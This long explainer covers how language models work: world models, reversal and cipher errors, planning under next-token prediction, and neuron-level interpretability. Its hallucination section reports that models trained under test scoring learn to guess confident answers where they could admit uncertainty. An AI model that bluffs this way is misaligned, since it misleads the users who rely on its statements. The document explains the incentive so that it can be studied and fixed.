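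Othello-GPT is a more direct test, since it was trained only on form. It learned the layout of the board and which player held each square. But nothing in its training connects the token for C4 to a square on a physical board, and any other game with the same structure would have produced the same network. So text can teach the relations among things without connecting any of them to objects in the world. If meaning requires that connection by definition, Othello-GPT has no meaning, but then we can no longer use the definition to predict what such a system will be unable to do. Many current models also train on images, so the premise of learning from text alone doesn't apply to them.

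The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and colleagues. The paper describes a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language from its training data according to how they usually combine, "without any reference to meaning". Most of the paper is about other problems, such as the energy that large models use and the biases in training datasets too large to document.

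The stitching claim is about mechanism, and it is false for Othello-GPT, which tracked the board and so could handle the quarter of the game tree left out of its training. The claim also doesn't fit the Dallas example, where changing the model's internal representation of "Texas" to "California" changed the answer to Sacramento.

In a related objection quoted in The New Atlantis, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in 2023 that language models are incapable of understanding because they lack "generative world models". The Othello results are evidence that world models can form. The orbit results support a weaker version of his objection, that these world models can be partial and tied to one task.

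### When the right answer is an unlikely string

Even a model that has learned the right procedure can make errors that come from its training objective. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that a system trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is likely text. They gave GPT-4 messages in a simple cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. It decoded 51% of them correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when the answer was an unlikely one. A program that followed the decoding procedure would do equally well on both.

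Probability explains how a model decoding a cipher can choose a common word over the correct, rarer one. Suppose the model has partly decoded a word, and the partial decoding favours "quail" over "quiet" by three to one. If "quiet" is ten times as common in that position, the combined odds favour "quiet" by ten to three. This would be the right way to guess a word in ordinary text with a few smudged letters, but it is wrong for a cipher because the letters determine the answer completely. A model that followed the decoding procedure exactly would have no doubt about the word, so how common it was would not matter.

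In 2024, McCoy and colleagues repeated these tests on OpenAI's o1. It did much better than earlier models, but it still did better on likely answers and used fewer reasoning tokens to reach them. Current chatbots can often avoid the problem by writing and running a short program, since the program's output doesn't depend on how common a sentence is.

### Facts that work in only one direction

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't use them to answer questions about B. The researchers trained models on invented facts, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*." The models could then say what Hawthorne composed, but when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, they were no more likely to give Hawthorne's name than a random name.

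The effect is milder for real facts. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, for example answering that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When given the parent and asked for the child, it was right only 33% of the time. People write about Cruise and mention his mother far more often than the reverse, so the training text contains many more examples in the first direction.

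Training on a fact in one direction doesn't teach the model the reverse, because the loss only trains it to predict each token from the tokens before it. The sentence about Hawthorne raises the probability of the title after the name. It doesn't train the model to predict the name after the title, and the causal mask prevents the model from using the title when it processes the name. A neuron could store the fact with input weights that respond to "Hawthorne" and an output vector that promotes *Abyssal Melodies*. The reverse question would need a different neuron that responds to the title and promotes the name. The chain rule doesn't force the two directions to agree either, because "Hawthorne composed it" and "it was by Hawthorne" are different texts with their own probabilities.

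This limits how models recall facts from their weights, not how they reason with them. If the sentence is in the context, models easily answer the question in either direction, so a chatbot that finds the right web page avoids the problem. Researchers have also reduced it by training on reversed text. The 79% and 33% figures come from a 2023 model, so they are a poor guide to how often current models fail on famous people.

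### Why models make up facts

The best-known error is the hallucination, a false statement that sounds plausible. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. (The real date is in autumn.)

They explain such errors by comparing writing with a simpler task, judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are errors chosen at random. A language model can take this test if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors. The rate at which the model writes errors then satisfies

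$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$ is its error rate on the test, and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements. $\delta$ is the difference between how often statements above the threshold appear in the model's output and how often they appear in the training text.

The proof takes two steps:

1. Each error that the model wrongly accepts has a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The share of errors it accepts is therefore at most the total probability with which it writes them.
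2. Each valid statement that it wrongly rejects is below the threshold. The training text produces statements below the threshold about as often as the model does, to within $\delta$. The model's own statements there are mostly errors, because valid ones can contribute at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$.

Adding the two gives the formula. A model that can't tell valid statements from errors must therefore write errors, unless $\delta$ is large. Ordinary pretraining keeps $\delta$ small because, if $\delta$ were large, the model could reduce its loss by scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down.

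The argument applies to any system that learns to match the distribution of its training text, whether or not it predicts one token at a time. Kalai and colleagues write that viewing a model as autocomplete matters no more than the fact that people speak one word at a time.

Birthdays are the clearest example of facts that a model can't infer from patterns in other text. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) linked such facts to a method, going back to Alan Turing, that uses the facts appearing only once to estimate how much is missing. Suppose a training text mentions birthdays many times, and 20% of those mentions concern a person whose birthday appears only once. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of further mentions would concern people whose birthdays haven't appeared at all. The model can only guess those birthdays, and about 364 guesses in 365 are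 wrong.

For facts of this kind, the 2025 paper proves that, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \ge s - \frac{2}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $s$ is the share of mentions that are the only one of their kind and $N$ is the number of training examples. With $s$ = 0.2, 364 possible wrong dates and $\delta$ = 0, the minimum error rate is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for a hundred million.

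Models also make things up when there is a pattern but they can't represent it. A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, so it can't distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of", which both end in "out of". It gives "her mind" the same probability in both cases, so it must get at least half of them wrong.

There are several objections to the argument about missing facts. The bound assumes that answers are random and unrelated, which is true of birthdays but not of most facts. It also assumes that users ask about the people in the training text, in the same proportions as they appear there. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2023 bound needs an extra assumption about how probable different facts are. Without it, the bound is uninformative once the training text is large enough compared with the number of unseen statements.

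A more basic objection is that models could say they don't know. Kalai and colleagues agree, and write that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A system that answered questions using a database and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. But it would predict text poorly, because people seldom write that they don't know someone's birthday. Post-training could teach a model to say it doesn't know, since the model no longer has to match the training text.

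They argue that it often doesn't because tests reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose that tests state a confidence level $t$ in the instructions and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. With $t$ = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. An answer that is 80% likely to be right then earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point on average, so "I don't know" is the better choice.

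The argument in this part of the paper is based on incentives, not on an experiment in which different scoring produced a more honest model. It is still plausible, because reinforcement learning on checkable answers typically uses the same scoring. Search tools help, but the model still has to search when it doesn't know the answer, and training under this scoring does little to teach it that a lucky guess is worse than a fact it looked up.

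## Does producing one token at a time prevent planning?

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues that small errors ruin long texts when a model writes one token at a time. If each token has a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the probability that $n$ tokens in a row are right is

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

At an error rate of 1%, this is 0.366 for 100 tokens.

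The formula assumes that every token has the same, independent risk of error, but errors can cluster. Suppose 5% of 100-token texts go wrong after the 80th token and stay wrong until the end. The average error rate is still 1%, but 95% of the texts contain no error at all. The formula also assumes that errors are never repaired, but reasoning models sometimes correct errors in their written working. If a model corrects nine errors out of ten, the chance of 100 tokens without a lasting error rises to about 0.905. The formula also counts any departure from one exact text as an error, though most requests have many good answers.

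In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan add that the argument is about whether a model can carry out a plan, not whether it has one. A model that picks the right step 99% of the time must already have learned a good plan, and software that checks each step and backtracks after mistakes could recover that plan.

### What the chain rule leaves open

By the chain rule of probability, next-token probabilities can express any distribution over whole texts, including texts whose writers chose the ending first. So in principle, writing from left to right doesn't rule out any kind of text. But the probabilities may be hard to compute, and training may not find them.

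Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, give the example of a sentence that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". Someone can easily write a true sentence like this by choosing two primes and multiplying them. A model that writes from left to right reaches the product before the primes, so it has to factor the product, which many researchers assume is infeasible for large enough primes.

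Cao and Vempala's main result is more favourable to next-token training. It concerns a checker that reads the start of a real document and $k$ tokens that follow, then judges whether those tokens are real or came from the network. They prove that if a network has the lowest next-token loss possible for its size, and a slightly larger network could hardly do better, no checker of limited size can reliably tell the difference. This holds for any $k$, even though the loss scores only one token at a time.

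The proof works by turning a successful checker into a better predictor. Suppose the checker flags 30% of the model's passages but only 10% of real ones, an advantage of $\alpha = 0.2$. Multiplying the probability of every flagged passage by $e^{-0.2}$ and rescaling reduces the model's share of flagged passages to 26%. This also lowers its average loss on a real passage by about 0.036. In general, the loss per token falls by at least

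$$\frac{\alpha^2}{4k}$$

A network that includes the checker could therefore predict better. If no slightly larger network does, there is no such checker.

The theorem covers recurrent networks, not transformers, and assumes that training finds the lowest loss, which gradient descent may not do. For 100-token passages and an advantage of 0.1, the margin is only 0.000025 per token, about as small as the gain from solving the detective novel in the previous section. The network's size grows only moderately with $k$, but the bound on its running time grows faster than exponentially. The theorem can therefore hold for prime factors, which are easy to check by multiplying but may take very long to find.

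### The path-star task

Bachmann and Nagarajan think next-token training may never teach a model to plan, which would be a more serious problem than compounding errors. They designed a simple task to show this. Several paths lead outward from a start node, and the model must write the path that ends at a given goal. For example, the paths might be 5 → 31 → 8 → 60 and 5 → 17 → 42 → 9. The prompt lists their six links in random order, followed by the start, 5, and the goal, 9. The right answer is 5, 17, 42, 9.

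The task is easy when done backwards. Only 42 leads to 9, only 17 leads to 42, and only 5 leads to 17. But the model has to write 17 first, so it must work out the whole path before it writes the first step.

During training, the context always contains the true answer so far (teacher forcing), and this allows a shortcut:

| Answer so far | Next node | How the network can predict it |
|---|---|---|
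| 5 | 17 | Find the path that ends at 9 |
| 5, 17 | 42 | Look up the link that starts at 17 |
| 5, 17, 42 | 9 | Look up the link that starts at 42 |

Induction heads do this kind of link lookup, so the network learns it quickly. After that, training on the later nodes doesn't help it learn to search backwards from the goal. Only predicting the first node still requires that search, and a partly correct search gets no credit, because one wrong step usually leads to the wrong node. If each of five steps had ten possible operations, the network would have to find one combination out of 100,000 without any sign that it was getting closer.

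The researchers trained several models on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. These are the results for GPT-2 Large, with five nodes per path including the start:

| Training | 2 paths | 5 paths | 10 paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.9% | 19.4% | 10.3% |
| Path written backwards, goal first | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| True answer hidden during training | 99.9% | 99.0% | 97.8% |

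With ordinary training, the model did no better than picking a path at random. A smaller transformer and Mamba, which isn't a transformer, failed in the same way. The models had learned only the shortcut, so when the researchers chose a first node at random, the models almost always followed that path to its end, even if it led away from the goal.

Writing the path backwards turns every step into a lookup. A reasoning model could get the same benefit by writing out the backward path in its reasoning before it answers. The last row of the table comes from "teacherless" training, which replaces the answer in the context with dummy tokens and has the network predict all the nodes at once. This removes the shortcut but makes training harder. Teacherless training failed even for GPT-2 Large when there were 20 paths or when the paths had 20 nodes, and the smaller transformer learned only the easiest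 graph.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but didn't test, that the problem extends to stories. A plot twist depends on a secret that the author chose before writing the opening, but a model trained on the finished story can predict the revelation from the clues already in its context.

*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) reproduced the failure. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) then showed that small changes make the task learnable with ordinary next-token training. These include asking for the path to a random node along the way instead of always to the end, mixing graphs of different sizes, and corrupting some of the answer tokens in the context. Frydenlund's explanation is that all of these changes give the network easier versions of the same backward search, so it can learn the search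 in stages.

None of the changes worked well on larger graphs, and the models were very small, but the results weaken the claim that next-token training can't teach planning. Ordinary text, like the modified task, contains problems of many sizes. Results on the original task still show that a network can predict nearly every token of an answer correctly without learning the one decision the answer depends on.

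### How later tokens shape earlier computation

Each loss scores the prediction of a single token, but it can change what the network computes at any earlier position. If computing information about Texas at "Dallas" would help predict "Austin" later, backpropagation adjusts the weights to compute it there, even if it doesn't help predict the next word, "is".

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write this as a sum. If $\theta_i$ stands for the weights as the network uses them at position $i$, and $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$, the full gradient is

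$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \sum_{i}\sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

The terms with $j = i$ improve each position's own prediction, while those with $j > i$ change the computation at position $i$ to improve the prediction at a later position $j$. A text with 1,000 predictions has 1,000 terms of the first kind and 499,500 of the second, though many of the 499,500 are tiny.

This makes planning possible, but it may not be necessary, because information that helps with the next token often helps with later ones too. Wu and colleagues call such by-products "breadcrumbs" and work done specifically for later tokens "pre-caching". To separate the two, they trained "myopic" models without the terms for $j > i$.

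In an artificial task, some answers required applying a complicated function to each of the previous ten inputs and adding the results. An ordinary two-layer transformer learned to compute the function for each input as it arrived, before the input showed whether the result would be needed. When 30% of the answers required the sum, its error was 0.003. The myopic version's error was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

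The difference was much smaller on real text. A model the size of the smallest GPT-2 reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that could use only the current token reached 5.33. The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context, which suggests that models of this size rely mostly on breadcrumbs. The texts were only 64 tokens long, so there was little to plan for. In further tests with models with up to 2.8 billion weights, pre-caching became more important as the models grew.

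### Planning a rhyme

Boris the Brave compares writing to driving. A driver makes one turn at a time, but has usually chosen the destination before setting off. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning in a language model. An internal representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word, and it must also influence the words before it so that they lead up to it. Predicting the model's later words from its activations isn't enough to show planning. They point out that a probe could easily do this for a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6, though counting like this requires no plan.

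In the best-known test, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Using an attribution graph, the researchers traced "rabbit" back to the line break before the second line. Before the model had written a word of that line, features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

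The researchers tested this by suppressing the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and adding a feature for "green" from another poem. They did this at each token in turn, and only the change at the line break affected the last word.

The plan also affected the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features helped produce the word "like" by activating features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote words that led to "habit" instead. When they let it write the whole line again, its structure changed to suit the new ending. Both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions therefore hold for this couplet.

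It is less clear how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the features may not have captured its plan. In a separate test on 25 poems, they added a planned word, either "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. The 70% figure measures how well an existing plan controls the line, so it can't be used to estimate how often the model plans.

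Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the analysis on Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, using natural language autoencoders instead of attribution graphs. The description of the activation at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the description, then added the resulting change in the reconstructed vector, $\Delta$, to the residual stream $h$ at the line break only:

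$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. In one sample, the second line became "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

The edit worked about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" about equally common as endings. Some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Neither new word rhymes with "grab it", so the edit overrode the rhyme instead of making the model find a new one. It also changed the topic from carrots to cheese, which may explain part of the effect. This is good evidence that the activation at the line break influences the ending, but it comes from a single couplet.

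### Planning in smaller models

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, starting with a much shorter task. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" rather than "a" if the next word will be "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a", while the largest correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time. Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. Setting such features to zero made the correct "an" less likely, and strengthening them fivefold helped models that had got it wrong.

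Couplets were harder. The larger Qwen3 models rhymed over half the time and often identified a rhyme in advance, which meets the first condition for planning. But they seldom shaped the rest of the line to suit the rhyme, which is the second condition.

Two other studies suggest that planning at the line break depends on model size. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that probes could read the coming rhyme especially well at the line break only in the largest Qwen3 and Llama 3 models it tested. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) found no sign of such planning in four open models with at most 2.6 billion weights. When Jacopin steered the models toward a word at the line break, that word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme stayed the same. Replacing the entire vector at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme changed the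 ending in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

Jacopin presents this as a limit on where the result applies, not as a refutation of the experiments on Claude. Small models can apparently rhyme by choosing the rhyming word only when they reach it.

### Training that looks further ahead

Developers can also reward looking ahead directly. In multi-token prediction, the network has $k$ output layers instead of one, and each learns to predict a token at a different distance. At position $t$, the loss is

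$$\ell_t = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{m=1}^{k} \log P_m(x_{t+m} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

With $k = 1$, this is the ordinary loss. The model can still write one token at a time by using only the first output layer.

On path-star graphs, the second output layer has to predict a node without seeing the one before it, so it can't simply look up a link. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, found that models trained with $k = 2$ solved graphs with two paths of five nodes every time, while models trained the ordinary way stayed at 50% accuracy. In a simplified two-layer transformer, the first layer learned to find the goal, and the second learned to find the node that leads to it. The gains on other puzzles varied. With $k = 7$, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 87.5% on a logic problem called 3-SAT, but only from 60.3% to 64.9% on Countdown, where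 the model combines numbers to reach a target.

DeepSeek-V3 and other large models have adopted forms of multi-token prediction, but it isn't a complete solution. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that multi-token prediction failed on graphs with five paths of length five, even with four output layers. A network trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved them perfectly. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that multi-token objectives made ordinary next-token predictions worse. In its tests, a network trained to predict its own next internal state solved close to 100% of the path-star graphs.

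Latent lookahead, from Noci and colleagues, also changes how the model generates text. At selected positions, the network feeds its final vector back in as if it were the next token's embedding, and repeats this several times before it picks a token. Training adjusts the network so that these extra vectors predict the true tokens that follow. Each extra vector can use information from those before and after it, so the network can revise its first choice based on its predictions for later tokens. In a Sudoku, for example, the first empty cell might allow 1 or 3. If a later cell in the same row can only be 3, the first must be 1.

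| Training | 4 × 4 Sudoku | 9 × 9 Sudoku | ProsQA (logic) | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 12.5% | 80.5% | 18.5% |
| Extra "pause" tokens | 86.0% | 12.5% | 82.5% | 19.5% |
| Latent lookahead | 93.5% | 35.5% | 91.8% | 21.5% |

The pause tokens give the network more computation without teaching it to look ahead. They didn't help at all on the full-size Sudoku, so extra computation alone can't explain the gain there. Looking ahead is slower, because every step of it requires another run of the network.

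Diffusion language models drop the left-to-right order. They start with a masked or noisy version of the whole text and refine it over several rounds, so they can fill in the unambiguous cells of a Sudoku first and leave the ambiguous ones until later. Noci and colleagues cite large gains from this approach on Sudoku and similar puzzles. Sudoku suits it especially well because the answer has a fixed length and the easiest cell to fill can be anywhere in the grid.

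## How much of the network can be explained so far?

The studies of "rabbit", "Austin" and line breaks explain a few behaviours of a few models. To explain a whole network, researchers would need a complete set of parts that people can describe one at a time. By 2023, much of the field had given up on interpreting individual neurons, the obvious candidates for these parts.

### Why single neurons looked unreadable

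Many neurons respond to things that seem to have nothing in common. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. One neuron in an image model responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, responded to academic citations, English dialogue, requests to web servers and Korean text.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata recalls two projects from 2023 that tried to measure how interpretable neurons are. At Anthropic, a rater scored the neurons of a one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. At OpenAI, an automated project that Cammarata had started found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

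The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. For example, four neurons can represent six concepts if each concept activates a different pair:

| Concept | Active neurons |
|---|---|
| Korean text | 1 and 2 |
| Web requests | 1 and 3 |
| Citations | 1 and 4 |
| Dialogue | 2 and 3 |
| Recipes | 2 and 4 |
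| Chess | 3 and 4 |

A network could represent six concepts with four neurons by using a different pair of neurons for each concept. Neuron 1 would then seem meaningless by itself, because it would respond to Korean text, web requests and citations. Later layers could still detect each concept from its pair, as long as only one concept was present. If all four neurons were active, the text might contain Korean and chess, web requests and recipes, or citations and dialogue. The scheme therefore works only for concepts that rarely occur together, which is true of most concepts.

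Real networks have far more room. A space of 4,096 dimensions has only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Two random directions of length 1 typically have a dot product of about 1/64, or 0.016. If 100 other concepts are active at strength 1, they shift the reading of any one concept by about $\sqrt{100}/64$, or 0.16. A concept that is present (around 1) is still clearly different from one that is absent (around 0).

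Superposition is only one possible cause of polysemantic neurons, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Suppose a network has two neurons and two concepts, and represents the concepts as (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both concepts, even though each concept could have its own neuron.

### Sparse autoencoders and what they cost

If concepts are directions spread over many neurons, researchers can search for the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild an activation vector $h$ from a small number of features:

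$$f = \max(0, W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The transcoders behind attribution graphs predict a block's output from its input, while a sparse autoencoder reproduces the same vector it receives. It has many more features than $h$ has numbers, and training keeps most of them at zero by minimising

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

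The features were much easier to read than neurons. In Anthropic's 2023 test, their median rating was 12 out of 14.

The rebuilt vector never quite matches the original. Part of the error comes from the penalty $\lambda$. Suppose a vector contains an amount $a$ of one feature, and the feature's direction has length 1. Minimising $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$ gives $f = a - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, an amount of 2 becomes 1.8, and any amount below 0.2 becomes 0. Later designs avoid this shrinkage but still lose information.

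The lost information matters to the model's predictions. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that putting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a model usually made its predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computation. It added that many people missed this because papers reported the rise in loss on a linear scale. That scale is misleading because a small rise in loss can correspond to a large cut in training computation. The refitted Chinchilla formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.974. With a tenth of the computation, the best achievable loss would be about 2.05, which is only 4% higher, and with a hundredth it would be about 2.17.

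Autoencoders have improved since then, but Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had spent much of 2024 working on them, wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025 that the autoencoders' error showed no sign of disappearing. The team had expected classifiers built from a few features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The features were more useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's internal record of whether it can recall facts about a person.

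### The return to neurons

Meanwhile, some researchers kept studying neurons. In the study that traced a version of the Dallas question to neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, the research lab Transluce found that explanations based on neurons were as compact as those based on sparse autoencoders. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether the model used a singular or a plural verb. For the Dallas question, small groups of neurons handled single steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and changing those neurons changed the answer.

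In October 2026, Cammarata reported preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activation in a gated feed-forward block can be positive or negative, so Cammarata counts each sign separately as a "pole". About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results in models with trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 1.7% from 2023, because the models, the tools and the standard for "interpretable" all changed.

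Some neurons respond to things that seem unrelated but turn out to be connected. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things. Another neuron, which responds to the *Titanic*, also seemed to respond to unrelated text, but in many of those cases the next word was "boat". The analysis tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

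Cammarata also tested the superposition explanation on the type of image model that had inspired it. If a network combines unrelated concepts because it lacks room, smaller versions should have more of these mixtures. Cammarata trained improved versions over a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the smaller ones had coarser concepts instead. For example, a smaller version used one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger version had a neuron for each kind. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original design were interpretable, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same training data and model size. This is good evidence against superposition as the cause of the mixtures in that image model, but language models have to be tested separately.

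Both views may be right about different parts of a language model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons, partly because the stream has a much greater need for compression. In Llama 3 8B, 458,752 neurons write to a stream of 4,096 numbers, or 112 neurons for each number. Their output vectors can't all be at right angles to each other, even if every neuron has a single clear function.

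### What the neurons add

A neuron can respond to several kinds of text and still have the same effect each time. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, therefore used the Jacobian lens to read neurons' output vectors and see what they add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It promotes "John" in both cases, since the software is called John the Ripper. An automated description of what activates the neuron did not mention the name.

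Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Each fact was still spread across neurons, and the researchers usually had to change many of them to make the model get it wrong. But most of the neurons involved represented concepts related to the fact, so researchers could see how the model recalled it.

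### How many neurons matter

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, they kept only the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the loss by 2.9%.

They then grouped each neuron's strong activations by the neurons that caused them and the later neurons that used the result. Most neurons had only one such group that mattered much. One neuron, for example, was mainly for Colorado and only rarely for tornadoes. They acknowledged that some neurons do have unrelated roles.

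AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways. A second model, given only the description, judged whether the neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random texts. The researchers also removed neurons and replaced their strong activations with ones simulated from the descriptions, which reversed 73% of the reversible damage. The descriptions could also be used to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This last result is especially good evidence, because a description that only summarised known examples would be unlikely to lead to stronger ones.

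The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because random texts are easy to tell apart from texts about a neuron's usual subject. Strong activations are also rare. Suppose 1% of passages strongly activate a neuron, and its description correctly classifies 95% of those passages and 95% of the rest. Out of 10,000 passages, the description would flag 95 of the 100 that strongly activate the neuron and 495 of the 9,900 that don't, so only about 16% of the flagged passages would strongly activate it.

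A 2.9% rise in the loss also isn't trivial. For a model with Chinchilla's loss, it would be equivalent to training with about a sixth of the computation. The comparison is rough, since Qwen3.6 is a very different model, but it shows that the removed activations helped the model predict the next token.

### What the percentages depend on

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on thresholds. The main one is how strong an activation must be to count, because a neuron's weaker activations cover a wider range of texts. The *Titanic* neuron, for example, activates weakly on stories about other voyages and on steam engines. Cammarata found that about 97% of neurons in small samples were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations counted. The figure also depends on what counts as one job, such as whether recognizing the same idiom in two languages is one job or two.

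The share of neurons that matter also depends on how researchers count them. Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8%, but this figure excludes the shared expert, a block that processes every token and that they left intact. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons when the shared expert is included. Ranking all active neurons together lowers this to 12%.

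inneratom-ai also measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In all four families of ordinary models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models had so many more neurons that the number they needed still rose:

| Family | Model sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
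|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma model had a perfect one-line description, reading them all for a single token would take more than three days at one line per second. A narrow question, such as why a verb is singular, may involve only a hundred neurons. But whether a model deceives a user or abandons a task could depend on many neurons over thousands of tokens, and the descriptions alone wouldn't explain how those neurons combine. They also leave out attention, which determines what information reaches the neurons.

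In mixture-of-experts models, the router sends each expert only certain tokens, which can make the expert's neurons look more selective than they are. When inneratom-ai used a simple statistical method instead of the router to group the same tokens in two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. This may not be true of the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

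testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that a good theory should predict behaviour in new situations, and so the texts in these tests matter a great deal. The post suggests trying the descriptions on gibberish, glitch tokens, system prompts, malicious prompts, and patterns that the model has to learn from its context. These are also the cases where people most need an explanation, since a model's behaviour on ordinary text is easier to predict just by reading the prompt.

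Evidence from the image model AlexNet also counts against using neurons as the units of explanation. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that explanations based on AlexNet's neurons were less complete and harder to understand than ones based on the directions in which activations vary most. This may be weak evidence about current language models, because AlexNet dates from 2012 and Cammarata's results suggest that newer architectures have clearer neurons.

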